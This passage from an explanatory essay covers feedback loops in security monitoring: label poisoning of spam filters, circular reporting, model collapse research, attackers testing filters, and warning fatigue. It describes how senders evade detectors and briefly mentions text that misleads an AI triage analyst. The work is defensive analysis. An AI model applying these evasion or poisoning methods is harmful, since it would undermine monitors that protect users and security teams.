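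Data that the model can't influence make retraining more stable. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers the case where a share *α* of the data stays the same whatever the model does. The response then shrinks to (1 − *α*) × ε. If a quarter of the junk reports came from people who ignored the filter, the response would fall from 1.2 to 0.9, and retraining would eventually settle. For a security team, the most useful unaffected data are probably intrusions that customers or police discover without the team's help.

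### Deliberately false labels

Models like these provide most of the evidence that tired analysts' honest mistakes can corrupt a detector. There is better evidence of people corrupting labels on purpose. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless.

Spammers have tried something similar on Gmail, where users can report that the filter has wrongly marked a message as spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes advanced groups that reported huge numbers of their own spam as "not spam". Google, where Bursztein led research on preventing abuse, saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any worked.

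Google's remedies would also limit the damage from honest mistakes. A company can cap how much of the training data comes from any one person. It can run the new detector alongside the old one and investigate large differences in their results before switching. It can also reject a detector that fails on a standard test set of labeled attacks and harmless events. The company has to update that set regularly, or a detector could pass while missing every attack invented since the last update.

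### A monitor's own claims as evidence

In circular reporting, a claim returns to the organisation that made it and looks like independent confirmation. In the earlier example of a team watching ports, a single report put the probability of an explosion at about 4%. Suppose the team publishes a note about that report, and three news sites repeat the note without crediting the team. The team's software counts them as three new sources and raises the probability to 72%.

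The team now publishes a firmer note, two more sites repeat it, and the software estimates the probability at 98%, although nobody has learned anything new since the first report. Similarly, a senator wrote to NCMEC citing a misread version of its own count of AI-linked reports as evidence of a growing threat.

The team could keep a record of everything it publishes and compare new articles with that record. An article that adds no witness, picture or detail to the team's own note shouldn't count as a source. This test will sometimes reject an article by a careless journalist who did speak to a witness, so someone should contact the outlet before dismissing an important article.

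AI developers can create a similar loop by training models on text or images that earlier models produced. Successive models may then gradually get worse, a decline known as model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

Rare cases are especially easy to lose. Suppose one kind of attack makes up one in 1,000 examples, and each new model trains on 1,000 examples generated by the last. Even if every model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, the first batch has a 37% chance of containing no example of the attack. By the fifth batch, the chance that the attack has disappeared is about 73%, and later models cannot recover it. A detector's most important cases are rare, so a security company that trained each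 AI analyst only on the previous one's output would be taking a serious risk.

Larger batches delay the problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a lower limit on how far a simple statistical model drifts from the original data if each generation completely replaces the last. The limit depends on the number of generations squared, divided by the size of the smallest sample. Ten times as much data therefore allows only about three times as many generations before the limit reaches the same level.

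### Whether real data prevent collapse

Developers can keep their old data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models did not collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original real data instead of replacing it. In the example, the rare attack would remain in the first 1,000 examples, so every later model could still learn from it.

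*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It argues that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to the review *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "collapse", a problem that *Position* (2025) examines. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit over many generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data with one trained on the same amount of purely real data. A model can collapse in the second sense but not the first if its errors stop growing but remain higher than they would have been with real data alone.

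Keeping the old data may be enough to prevent collapse, even when they become a tiny part of the total. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under common assumptions, a standard statistical method for fitting models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that the samples grow slightly as the generations continue. When those assumptions fail, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly, even when the old data are kept. The examples that show this are artificial, and it is still unclear exactly which conditions are necessary.

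These results come from mathematics and controlled experiments. Real developers filter their data and keep adding new material, so synthetic material is unlikely to replace it entirely. A monitor's operators should permanently keep the cases that people confirmed by checking real evidence, and label any examples or verdicts that came from a model. Both steps take little effort. Without the labels, nobody can later remove the synthetic material or measure how much there is.

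### Filters that senders can test

When software closes junk automatically, senders can test their material against it. They submit many versions, see which ones pass and copy those. The company retrains the filter, and the senders start again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that researchers can treat such attacks as performative prediction, because each new model changes the inputs it will receive.

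Suppose someone submits 1,000 versions of a false report, and each has a 1% chance of passing the filter. About ten will pass. The sender then copies those ten, and the filter may not stop any of the copies.

Criminals were finding ways past detection systems long before language models. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against antivirus programs, and others that disguise a file until no program detects it and offer a warranty on the result. One spammer discovered that if an email contained several attachments of the same kind, Gmail showed only the last one. He filled an invisible first attachment with the names of reputable websites to make the message look safer to the filter. Senders can also get past triage with text that misleads an AI analyst, as in the attacks on security centres.

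Companies can slow this testing by limiting submissions. If each account can submit only ten reports, trying 1,000 versions takes 100 accounts. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents each, those accounts would cost $50. But limits also create demand for accounts, and Bursztein calls their widespread use a major reason for the active black markets in accounts and internet addresses. One company's limits can therefore leave other companies with more fake accounts to detect.

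Vague or delayed rejections also make it harder for senders to test the filters, though honest reporters learn less about what they did wrong. Combining several detection methods is probably better, because a sender has to get past all of them. If a version has a 1% chance of passing each of two independent filters, it has a one in 10,000 chance of passing both. The benefit is smaller if the filters share weaknesses.

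Filters work best when they detect something a sender can't easily do without. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, criminals used stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine it on Google's cloud computers. Google hadn't predicted the attacks, but it could recognise them from the unusual pattern of computing they required, since miners have to do the calculations even if they use a new account every day.

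Senders can also turn a filter against innocent people. Bursztein has seen attackers add fake likes to legitimate material, hoping Google would penalise its owner. If a monitor automatically blocked anyone linked to a flood, attackers could silence a rival by linking the rival to one.

### More filtering and more volume

A better filter may also attract more traffic. If it stops 90% of junk, a sender who wants 100 junk reports to reach human reviewers has to submit 1,000. If it stops 99%, the sender has to submit 10,000, which costs $100 at one cent each. The reviewers still receive 100 junk reports, and the filter has to process ten times as many.

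AI triage removes the sender's advantage only if checking a report costs less than producing one. The experimental AI analyst in the section on security centres cost roughly ten cents an alert. At that price, checking the 10,000 reports would cost the company $1,000. A simple program that first removed obvious copies could cut that bill considerably.

Once triage takes little effort, the company may add to the volume itself by connecting more sensors or accepting reports from people it used to turn away. It is unclear how often this happens. HackerOne received more and more submissions in 2026 even as it began closing clear-cut junk automatically, but better bug-finding tools are enough to explain the growth.

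### Warnings that people stop believing

A flood can also mean more false warnings for the people a monitor is supposed to protect, who then respond less often and suffer more harm when a threat is real. If they also stop sending in reports, the monitor loses true signals, and a larger share of its alerts will be false. The same doubt can lead people to reject real evidence, as when viewers dismissed authentic photographs from Iran as AI-generated.

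Tornado warnings again provide some of the best data. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

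This research helped persuade forecasters to raise their threshold, as did a survey after the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, where many residents had become used to hearing sirens. But Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and warning times had similarly large effects on casualties. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives merely by accepting worse detection in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. If they are right, the 2012 change may have done little for public safety.

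Survey results are less consistent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). On average, about 87% of tornado warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents estimated 39%. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether respondents there said they had taken protective action during a tornado.

People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, the opposite of what the loop would produce. Perhaps people who shelter more often have more false alarms to remember. Nearly 58% of respondents said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings, though people may not act as they say they would in a survey.

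The finding doesn't rule out an effect. A typical county had issued only about a dozen warnings in five years, too few to measure its false-alarm rate well, and people may misremember what they did. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 804 people by Trainor and others, which found less protective action in counties with more false alarms. Those respondents didn't know their county's rate either, so any effect of false alarms on their behaviour didn't depend on an accurate count.

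*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) uses data on people's movements, which do not depend on memory, to study responses to more than 3,000 alerts sent through a smartphone app. People sought shelter quickly at first, but their response weakened as the war went on. An earlier version of the study, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that responding to alerts prevented 35% to 45% of civilian casualties, and that a sustained response could have prevented another 8% to 15% of casualties in the later periods.

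People responded least to the app's alerts after living under a long state of emergency, and the alerts' accuracy didn't explain the decline. This suggests that they were worn out and hadn't simply learned to distrust the app. People can therefore stop responding to a monitor even if most of its warnings are true, so removing false alarms would solve only part of the problem.

Warnings that are more precise about location could help with both distrust and exhaustion, because fewer people would have to interrupt their day for a threat somewhere else. A monitor could also give the probability of an attack. If attacks follow three in ten of the warnings that give a 30% chance, those forecasts are accurate even though most of the attacks never come. People who can shelter easily may act on a 30% chance, while a hospital that would have to move its patients may wait for stronger evidence.

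Issuing fewer warnings may not restore trust in a monitor. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the Weather Service. A monitor that raises its threshold for warnings to regain trust may lose it again the first time it misses a serious threat.
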